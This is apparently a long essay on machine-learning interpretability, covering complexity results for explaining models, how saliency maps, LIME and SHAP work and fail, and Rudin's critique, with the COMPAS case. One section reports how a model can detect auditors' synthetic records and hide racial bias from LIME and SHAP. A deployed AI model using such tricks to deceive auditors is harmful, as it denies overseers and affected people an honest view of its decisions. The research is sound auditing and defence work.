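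These arguments show that linear models are more transparent than networks when both use the same inputs. But people choosing a model usually want a given level of accuracy, and which model is more transparent at that level depends on the problem. Where a few meaningful measurements predict well, the popular belief is right, and Lipton allowed in 2015 that networks may be harder to understand when there are few inputs. When a linear model needs thousands of engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, little about it is transparent except its training.

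### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried to test the popular ranking with proofs. For a given question about a model's decisions, they counted one kind of model as more interpretable than another if answering the question fell into a lower class of computational difficulty for the first kind. To simplify the mathematics, they considered only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

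Suppose a lender approves a loan if this score is at least zero, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = −4 + 3 × job + 2 × home + 2 × savings + 1 × old account − 3 × missed payment

An applicant with a job, a home, savings, an old account and no missed payments scores 4. At least two of these facts would have to change for the lender to refuse her. Losing her job or missing a payment would each lower her score by 3, more than any other single change. Neither is enough alone, but together they would bring her to −2. Her job, home and clean payment record are enough to guarantee approval, since she would still score 1 without savings or an old account, but no two facts are enough. With 10,000 inputs, a computer can find the smallest set of changes that leads to refusal and the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval in the same way, by ranking the inputs and working down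 from the top.

Ranking the inputs doesn't show how many combinations lead to approval. If the lender knows only that she has a job, 9 of the 16 combinations of the other four inputs lead to approval, and the total number of combinations doubles with every further input.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the approach from single decisions to the whole model. The last row below is theirs, and the others are from Barceló and colleagues. "Easy" means the computation needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method achieves this for every model, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The terms in brackets are the formal complexity classes.

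| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these inputs guarantee this decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this decision? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
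| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision the model can make? | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

For single decisions, the popular ranking largely holds. Trees are easier than networks on all four questions, and linear classifiers are easier on three. Linear classifiers and networks tie on the fourth, counting, although computers can approximate the count efficiently for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

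Neither trees nor linear classifiers are always easier to interpret. Anyone can follow a tree's branches, but finding the smallest set of features that guarantees its decision is hard, because a branch may contain questions that make no difference. Suppose a tree splits on income first and then, on both sides, approves everyone who has savings. The branch for a high-income applicant with savings tests both features, but savings alone guarantee approval. In a large tree, a computer may have to search through a vast number of subsets to find the smallest sufficient one.

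The ranking does not hold for questions about the whole model. Several of these questions, including whether an input ever matters, are as hard to answer for linear classifiers as for networks. The difficulty comes from the cut-off between yes and no. An input with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the score close enough to zero for that input to change the answer, and searching for such a combination among thousands of weights is a classic hard problem. A linear model that outputs the score itself avoids this difficulty because every input with a nonzero weight matters.

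Later results are less uniform. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote between just two linear models is enough to make sufficient reasons and smallest changes hard to find, while most questions remain manageable for a small, fixed number of trees. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones, though by Lipton's test of total size, people cannot take in deep trees. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some kinds of explanation are harder to find for sets of if-then rules than for trees. Because rules can overlap, it may be difficult to tell whether a set of them gives the same answer for every input.

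Additive models also vary in how hard their explanations are to compute. The repaired pneumonia model belongs to this family, apart from its terms for pairs of inputs. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) showed that smallest changes and smallest sufficient sets are easy to find if each input has only a few possible values. With continuous inputs, they remain easy to find if each curve is made of simple polynomials joined smoothly, but become hard to find if each curve is a neural network or a collection of trees.

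The sharpest reversal appears in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), which considers sets of inputs that, when fixed, preserve a decision with high probability rather than certainty. Finding such a set with no unnecessary inputs is hard for a single decision, even when the model is a tree, but easy even for a neural network when the probability is averaged over a given collection of cases. Fixing another input can make a particular decision less certain but never lowers the average, so a computer can discard inputs one by one until removing any other would lower the average too far.

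All these rankings assume that P differs from NP, or something stronger, and nobody has proved this. A more serious limit is that they concern the work a computer must do to *find* an explanation, while Lipton asks what a person can follow. The smallest sufficient set for a 10,000-variable linear model may be easy to compute and still contain 3,000 variables. Conversely, a hardness result describes how the work grows in the worst case and implies nothing about a small model. The network with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations. At three minutes each, a person could work through them all in about an hour and a half and then answer every question in the table. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure's results depend on the questions one picks, and they do not present it as the right definition of interpretability.

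### Different ways of being simple

Räz, in a paper subtitled "Simple isn't easy", looks instead at how people grasp simple models, and his answer helps explain why trees and linear models are hard to rank. People understand a linear model from the bottom up. The model adds up the separate contributions of its inputs, and each input affects the prediction in the same way for every patient. People have to understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the cases into groups, and they can't infer its prediction for one group from its prediction for another.

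Small trees don't generally share any of the mathematical properties that make linear models simple, such as smoothness or a steady rise or fall. The only functions in both families are constants, which give everyone the same prediction.

Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, greater size, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. Designers can often reduce one only by accepting more of another. A standard additive model allows almost any curve but no interactions, while another method, MARS, builds its curves from straight segments and allows some interactions, so neither is simpler in every respect. Deep networks usually do badly on all four counts, so Räz's account supports the popular view that typical networks are hard to understand.

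Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is more than one thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, we can state clearly what people understand about a particular tree or linear model. This reply is convincing for models this simple, but it doesn't yield an overall score, and Räz doubts that one exists. The small network in the first table has few inputs and parameters, but its inputs interact, while the linear model has no curves or interactions but has 10,000 variables. We can't use his four dimensions to rank the two, so Lipton is right to deny that linear models are strictly more interpretable.

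## How after-the-fact explanations are made, and how they have failed tests

A network with millions of weights is too large to work through by hand, but a program can run it, change its inputs and measure how the output changes. Most post-hoc explanations come from doing this for one prediction at a time. The usual result is an attribution, which gives each input a number that is supposed to measure how much it mattered to the prediction.

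### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. To make one, a program takes the network's score for one label, such as "husky", and calculates how fast that score would change if a single pixel changed slightly. This rate is called the gradient. One backward pass through the network's layers gives the gradient for every pixel, and the program shades each pixel according to its gradient.

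Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. They also have a problem called saturation: once a score has levelled off near its maximum, small changes hardly affect it, so even important pixels get gradients close to zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several variants that deal with these problems:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
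- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it step by step into the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the difference between the two images.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures.
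- GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions.

LIME works with any model, because it only needs to run the model and never looks inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing. In a photograph, the missing patches turn grey.
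3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to these outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

If f is the black box, g the linear model and π(z) the weight of copy z, the last step makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. As in the pneumonia case, the fault didn't show in the test score, but here a post-hoc explanation revealed it.

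If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, LIME's linear model won't describe it well there, though LIME can measure and report the poor fit. The explanation also depends on how the input is divided into parts. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so greying out patches won't explain the label. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts that choice among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

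Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and they join one at a time. An input that hasn't joined yet takes its value from a baseline, which may be one reference case or a collection of typical cases. Each time an input joins, the output may change. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of joining. For input j out of d inputs, the formula is

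φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline. The number of sets doubles with each added input, so programs usually estimate the values. Kernel SHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, with weights from game theory.

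Explanation by example presents similar cases rather than attributions. In the version Lipton describes, a program compares the values inside the network for a new case with those for past cases and shows the closest matches. A doctor might see a new tumour next to five old ones that the network represents in a similar way, but she would still have to work out what the six have in common.

### One function, different answers

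These methods can give different numbers for the same prediction even when all of them run correctly. Consider a model that multiplies its two inputs:

f = x₁ × x₂

Suppose a model calculates a market stall's takings by multiplying the price of an item by the number sold. If the price is 1 and the stall sells nothing, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 0. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is also 0.

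The gradient for each input equals the value of the other input, so it is 0 for the price and 1 for sales. When there are no sales, raising the price slightly adds no revenue, but each extra sale would add 1, so only sales (x₂) matter by this measure.

Shapley values for two inputs depend on four outputs:

- with both inputs at the baseline, f(0, 0) = 0
- with only x₁ at its real value, f(1, 0) = 0
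- with only x₂ at its real value, f(0, 0) = 0, because its real value is the same as its baseline value
- with both at their real values, f(1, 0) = 0

The output never changes when an input joins, so both Shapley values are 0 and neither input seems to matter.

Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures how a small change from the present values would affect the output. Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the baseline's, and here that difference is zero. A stallholder who wants to earn more needs the gradient. She would be badly wrong to conclude from the Shapley value of 0 that sales had no effect on her takings.

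Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is (0, 1), a stall that gives one item away, for which the output is again 0. Changing the price to its actual value first raises the output to 1, and then changing sales returns it to 0. In the other order, neither change affects the output. Averaging over the two orders gives +½ for the price and −½ for sales. The table adds the other methods, including a version of LIME that makes its copies by adding random noise to each number.

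| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | The effect of a tiny change in each input |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1 | The same effect, averaged over nearby points |
| LIME with random noise | 0 | 1 | The slopes of the best linear fit nearby |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | The effect of a tiny change, scaled by the input's size |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Each input's share of the difference from the baseline, along a straight path |
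| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Each input's share of that difference, averaged over joining orders |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 1) | ½ | −½ | The same kind of share, for a different baseline |

### The husky and the flute

Lipton warned that a saliency map applies only to the image it explains, whereas a linear model's weights apply to every case. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. A map that highlights a dog's ears therefore doesn't show that the network generally recognises dogs by their ears.

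Lipton also warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with an algorithm that produces plausible but misleading ones. Saliency maps ran this risk because visual appeal had often guided their design, as Adebayo and colleagues observe.

In Rudin's example, a photograph of a Siberian husky produces essentially the same saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Each map shows which part of the picture the network responds to but not what the network does with it. Rudin therefore objects to the common practice of publishing only the map for the correct label. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons, but the maps could be identical for every label even if the network were always wrong. Rudin would rather call the outputs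 of many such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

The two maps may be similar because the network uses the same pixels for both labels but in different ways, which would make the maps accurate but incomplete. Or they may be similar because the mapping method responds mainly to the photograph and hardly at all to the network. A single photograph is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

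### Saliency maps of randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. After each step they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. Their largest network, Inception v3, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and they randomised it in 17 stages. They also used small networks that classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

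In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produced the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map could not be explaining how images relate to their labels.

The gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, since their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

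Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these methods pass depends on whether the comparison includes the signs.

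Later papers disputed what the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a useful map must depend on the network, but they attribute the failures to the choice of images. When a picture contains one centred object, there is little else to highlight, and even a random network may respond to it. The maps for the trained and random networks can then look alike even when the method works properly.

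Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network they had trained to about 77% accuracy, but highlighted both objects for a random network. So Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, does depend on the network, at least on tasks like these.

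Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test is scored. A method scores well if its maps change when layers are randomised, so one that highlighted pixels at random would score very well, because random noise changes completely every time. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out the lake behind a fisherman, the layers above can't respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

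Binder and colleagues compared the results with an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how much the network's output changes. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, nearly reversing the 2018 ranking. Occlusion has a weakness too, because partly blurred photographs are unlike the ones the network learned from.

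The argument about lower layers is weaker when every layer is random, and the 2018 maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even then. Yona and Greenfeld's argument covers that case as well. The randomisation test remains useful as a minimum requirement, since a map that never depended on the network could not explain it. But passing is weak evidence when noise also passes, and failing on pictures of single objects doesn't rule a method out. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from a new kind of image classifier. A failure applies only to the method and images tested, and is no reason to reject saliency maps in general.

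### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

None of the models discussed so far was built to mislead the explanation method. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could build one that was, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how. Both methods run the model on artificial cases. The version of LIME attacked in the paper adds random noise to a person's data, and SHAP mixes some of the person's values with values from the baseline. The resulting records often don't resemble any real person's, so a program can learn to recognise them.

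Slack and colleagues trained such a detector and built a model around it. When a record looked real, the model based its decision on race or gender alone. When a record looked artificial, the model used a harmless feature instead. An auditor who ran LIME or SHAP would therefore mostly see the harmless behaviour, while real people would get the biased decisions.

They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule for defendants predicted high risk for every African-American and low risk for everyone else. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the harmless feature as most important, in place of race or gender. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision on real records.

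| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decision kept (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME kept the biased decision on every real record. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race a weight of 0 and the harmless feature a weight of 0.42.

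The attack was less effective against SHAP. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless features instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's explanations for only 67% of defendants. They attribute this to the rule that Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several inputs. The attack on SHAP also had a drawback for the attacker, because the detector sometimes misclassified real records as artificial and the model then applied the harmless rule to those people.

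The disguise works only against someone who tests the model with artificial records. An auditor with the model's decisions on real defendants would soon notice that they followed race at least nine times in ten. The attack also fails if the detector can't distinguish real records from artificial ones, so more realistic artificial records would be a defence. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the defendant experiment and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP. Some combinations detected hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. A company that knew which combination the auditor used could presumably still design a model to fool it.

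This trick applies to methods that rely on artificial cases, but saliency maps can be manipulated too. Slack and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed the maps as they wished by altering images too slightly for people to notice. Manipulation is therefore a problem for post-hoc explanation in general whenever the person who supplies the model has a reason to deceive, though some methods are easier to manipulate than others.

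### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 said they almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason to approve the loan.

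Krishna and colleagues then measured how much LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods disagreed, comparing all 15 pairs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative correlations for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large patches, had a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

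On the tables of defendants and loan applicants, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The market stall example splits the same way, with one pair giving (0, 1) and the other (0, 0). Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the methods measure different things. Someone with two conflicting explanations can often resolve the conflict by deciding what they want to know, but few practitioners seem to do this. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, respondents used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

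Explanation methods may not disagree solely because they answer different questions. They disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The developer can set how much disagreement to allow. Greater agreement would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations were right, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

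### What an attribution can reveal about a complex model

Users often read attributions as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. If income has a positive attribution in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this conclusion has no general justification for a large group of attribution methods.

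Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each input of an additive model separately, as though the other inputs were absent. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, one applicant scores 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, +0.1, to her income, whether the score rises or falls with income around her level. The attribution therefore compares her with the average applicant but doesn't show how a raise would affect her score.

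The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Imagine a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in one way or another near a given case, such as rising or falling with income. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right about each kind of model, in the worst case. For any complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. This requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to linear models, for which the methods work.

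An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret, as the stallholder's sales show. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that found Shapley values near zero for certain eligibility rules. The study concluded that these rules had no effect on its estimate of patients' survival, but the values alone could not establish that.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanations could be used to predict, in individual cases, whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. On tables of data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was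 close to guessing, though the test concerned single pixels and is weaker evidence about whether maps pick out the right regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can change the income in her record and look at the new scores. This is more reliable than SHAP for that purpose, but it answers only the question someone thought to ask. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, but not necessarily of larger ones.

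*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; revised 30 November 2026) gives a broader result about what a user can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Suppose the user knows what type of model a bank uses and sees its prediction for one person. Many models of that type would have made the same prediction, and the explanation rules out some of them. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of other cases, the remaining models cannot produce some pattern of predictions that was possible before.

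The table shows their main results for tabular data. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", for which a stated share of the cases that meet it get the same decision as the person in question.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a limit on steepness | Functions that also have a limit on how fast the slope can change |
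| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |

Counterfactual explanations, which present a similar case with a different decision, follow much the same pattern.

The negative results hold because complex models are flexible. A straight line with tiny wiggles can have almost any slope at a given point, so you can't infer its general direction from its gradient there. A deep enough tree can match any finite set of predictions and still have the required Shapley values, because its smallest branches can cover tiny regions that contain none of the cases being predicted. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

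In an additive model, each Shapley value is exactly the height of an input's curve at the person's value for that input, measured from the curve's average. SHAP is still uninformative if the curves can be trees of any depth. A doctor who received Shapley values from an additive model would learn only one point on each curve. The graphs in the pneumonia study showed the whole curve, so the doctors could see the effect of asthma.

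These results support an informal conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple. That would limit the whole approach of explaining complex models one prediction at a time, even with a well-chosen method, correct code and an honest company. This limitation differs from the one Rudin argues for, that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because an explanation can be exactly right by its own definition and still be uninformative.

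The negative results apply to users who know only the general type of model. A developer who knows the depth of the tree can learn more from an explanation, and Günther and colleagues suggest giving users such facts along with it. But they acknowledge that their standard for an informative explanation is low. SHAP meets it if users know that a tree has at most 20 levels, though a single explanation may reveal almost nothing about a million questions. Their results also concern only what users can rule out with certainty. It is not yet known whether many explanations could make some models improbable, or whether the results extend to images and text.

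Günther and colleagues still consider these methods useful for exploring data and finding bugs. The discovery that researchers made with LIME about the newsgroup posts fits that description, because they could check the suspicious words against the training data. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar case for science. Scientists often learn from simplified models they know are inaccurate, and an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis about nature that they then test by other means. Oh limits the argument to models that researchers can access freely and explanations that they validate by experiment. A rejected loan applicant usually has neither the access nor the means to run such a check.

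## Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes must be wrong

The failures described so far belong to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Rudin makes a more general claim. In her 2019 article she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" because of what an explanation is. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is a separate model that imitates most of what the black box does.
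2. If it matched the black box completely, it could take the black box's place, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So anyone who still needs the black box has an explanation that is wrong for some cases.
4. Nobody can know for certain which cases those are.
5. People can therefore trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Because the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, she concludes that nobody can rely on it or on the black box.

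### How far the argument reaches

Rudin's argument depends on the explanation being an imitation of the black box. That is true of surrogate models, simpler models fitted to a black box's outputs, such as the linear model that LIME fits around one prediction, but not of explanations that make no predictions of their own. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got her loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by lowering the debt in her record and running its model again. If the model now approves the loan, the statement is exactly true. Rudin has other objections to such counterfactual explanations, such as that the smallest change may differ from one person to another.

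A statement can also be true of a model without describing all of it. "Risk never falls as prior arrests rise" is true of Rudin's three-rule model for predicting rearrest, because extra past offences can change its prediction from no arrest to arrest but never the other way. The statement leaves out age and sex, so it could not replace the model. Rudin's spectrum of interpretability includes models that designers have constrained in this way. She makes another such statement about COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, when she says that it ignores how serious the current charge is. A judge who knows this can consider the charge separately, though it is hard to say how much weight to give it without seeing the formula.

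The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the black box is sound if the explanation is also simple. A short rule that matched a neural network on every possible input would be a correct explanation, and people could discard the network as needlessly complicated. Explanations *must* be wrong only when the black box is too complicated for any readable model to match. Some black boxes are opaque only because they are secret, and Rudin thinks COMPAS is one of them. Someone who worked out its formula would have a perfect explanation, but courts might still keep buying COMPAS.

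Rudin's claim that nobody can tell where an explanation is wrong is too strong if "wrong" means giving a different output from the black box. Anyone who can run both the explanation and the black box on a case can see whether they agree. If they agree on 90% of a random sample of 1,000 cases, the true rate for similar cases is probably within two percentage points of that. The estimate may not hold for unfamiliar cases, but the same is true of a black box's test score.

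Distrust of an explanation doesn't automatically extend to the black box, just as an inaccurate map gives no reason to think a road is unsafe. People who trusted the model only because of the explanation have lost their reason, but others may trust it because they have tested it. Rudin's point about repairs is stronger. When something looks odd, engineers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

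An imperfect explanation can still expose faults. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the equipment rather than the patient's illness. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

### The same predictions for different reasons

An explanation can reproduce a black box's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them, which Rudin considers a more important problem than imperfect agreement. Such an explanation has high fidelity, meaning that its outputs usually match the black box's, but it is not faithful, because it misdescribes how the black box computed its outputs.

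Suppose a black box predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior arrests and uses no other information. It makes predictions for 100 people in two groups of 50. In group A, 45 people have more than three prior arrests, and in group B only 5 do. Someone who doesn't know the rule fits a surrogate to the predictions and gets "predict arrest if the person is in group A".

| | More than three priors (black box predicts arrest) | Three or fewer (black box predicts no arrest) |
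|---|---|---|
| Group A (surrogate predicts arrest) | 45 people, models agree | 5 people, models disagree |
| Group B (surrogate predicts no arrest) | 5 people, models disagree | 45 people, models agree |

The surrogate agrees with the black box in 90 of 100 cases, but it relies on a variable that the black box never uses. Switching every person's group while leaving the arrest records alone would reveal this, because all 100 of the surrogate's predictions would reverse and none of the black box's would change.

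Choosing the surrogate with the highest fidelity can lead to a less faithful explanation. Suppose 15 of the 100 people have exactly four priors. The surrogate "predict arrest if the person has more than four priors" then agrees with the black box in only 85 cases, even though it uses the right variable and nearly the right cut-off. The group rule could even match every prediction for these people and still give the wrong reason, if everyone in group A had more than three priors and nobody in group B did. Rudin's short statement of her argument treats perfect fidelity and complete faithfulness as the same thing, but her case against explanations is stronger when they are distinguished, because comparing outputs can reveal a failure of fidelity but not a failure of faithfulness.

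In Rudin's example, a defendant receives an automated explanation that the model predicts his arrest because he is black, when the model uses only age and criminal history. That would confuse the defendant, his lawyer and the judge. The surrogate does reflect a real difference, since the black box predicts arrest for 90% of group A and 10% of group B. A court may care about that gap whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Excluding group membership from the inputs would not change this model's predictions, because the model doesn't use it.

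### What ProPublica inferred about COMPAS

Someone who can run a model can change one input at a time, but the journalists who investigated COMPAS had only a list of past scores. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica describes fitting a logistic regression to scores from Broward County, Florida, with race among the inputs. It concluded that black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin objects that this regression was a surrogate for COMPAS, so its use of race did not show that COMPAS used race.

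The criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS itself to be racially biased. But ProPublica also compared scores with what defendants later did, which required no surrogate. It found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have been rated a higher risk. Rudin's objection about faithfulness doesn't affect that comparison, but there are other difficulties with it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, and it is disputed whether unequal error rates are the right test of fairness.

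Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales built from a questionnaire. If that were exact, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, because they would belong to people with no earlier arrests and nothing else to raise their score. The lowest scores lay on a curve instead, and Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.026 after about 48.

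The curve matters because ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age groups and treated everyone within a group as the same age. On the estimated curve, age alone gives a 19-year-old a score of about −2.1 and a 24-year-old about −2.8. Suppose one group covers everyone under 25, and its black defendants are mostly 19 and its white defendants mostly 24. The regression would then attribute the difference of 0.7 to race, even if COMPAS did not use race.

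Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean square error).

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
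| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

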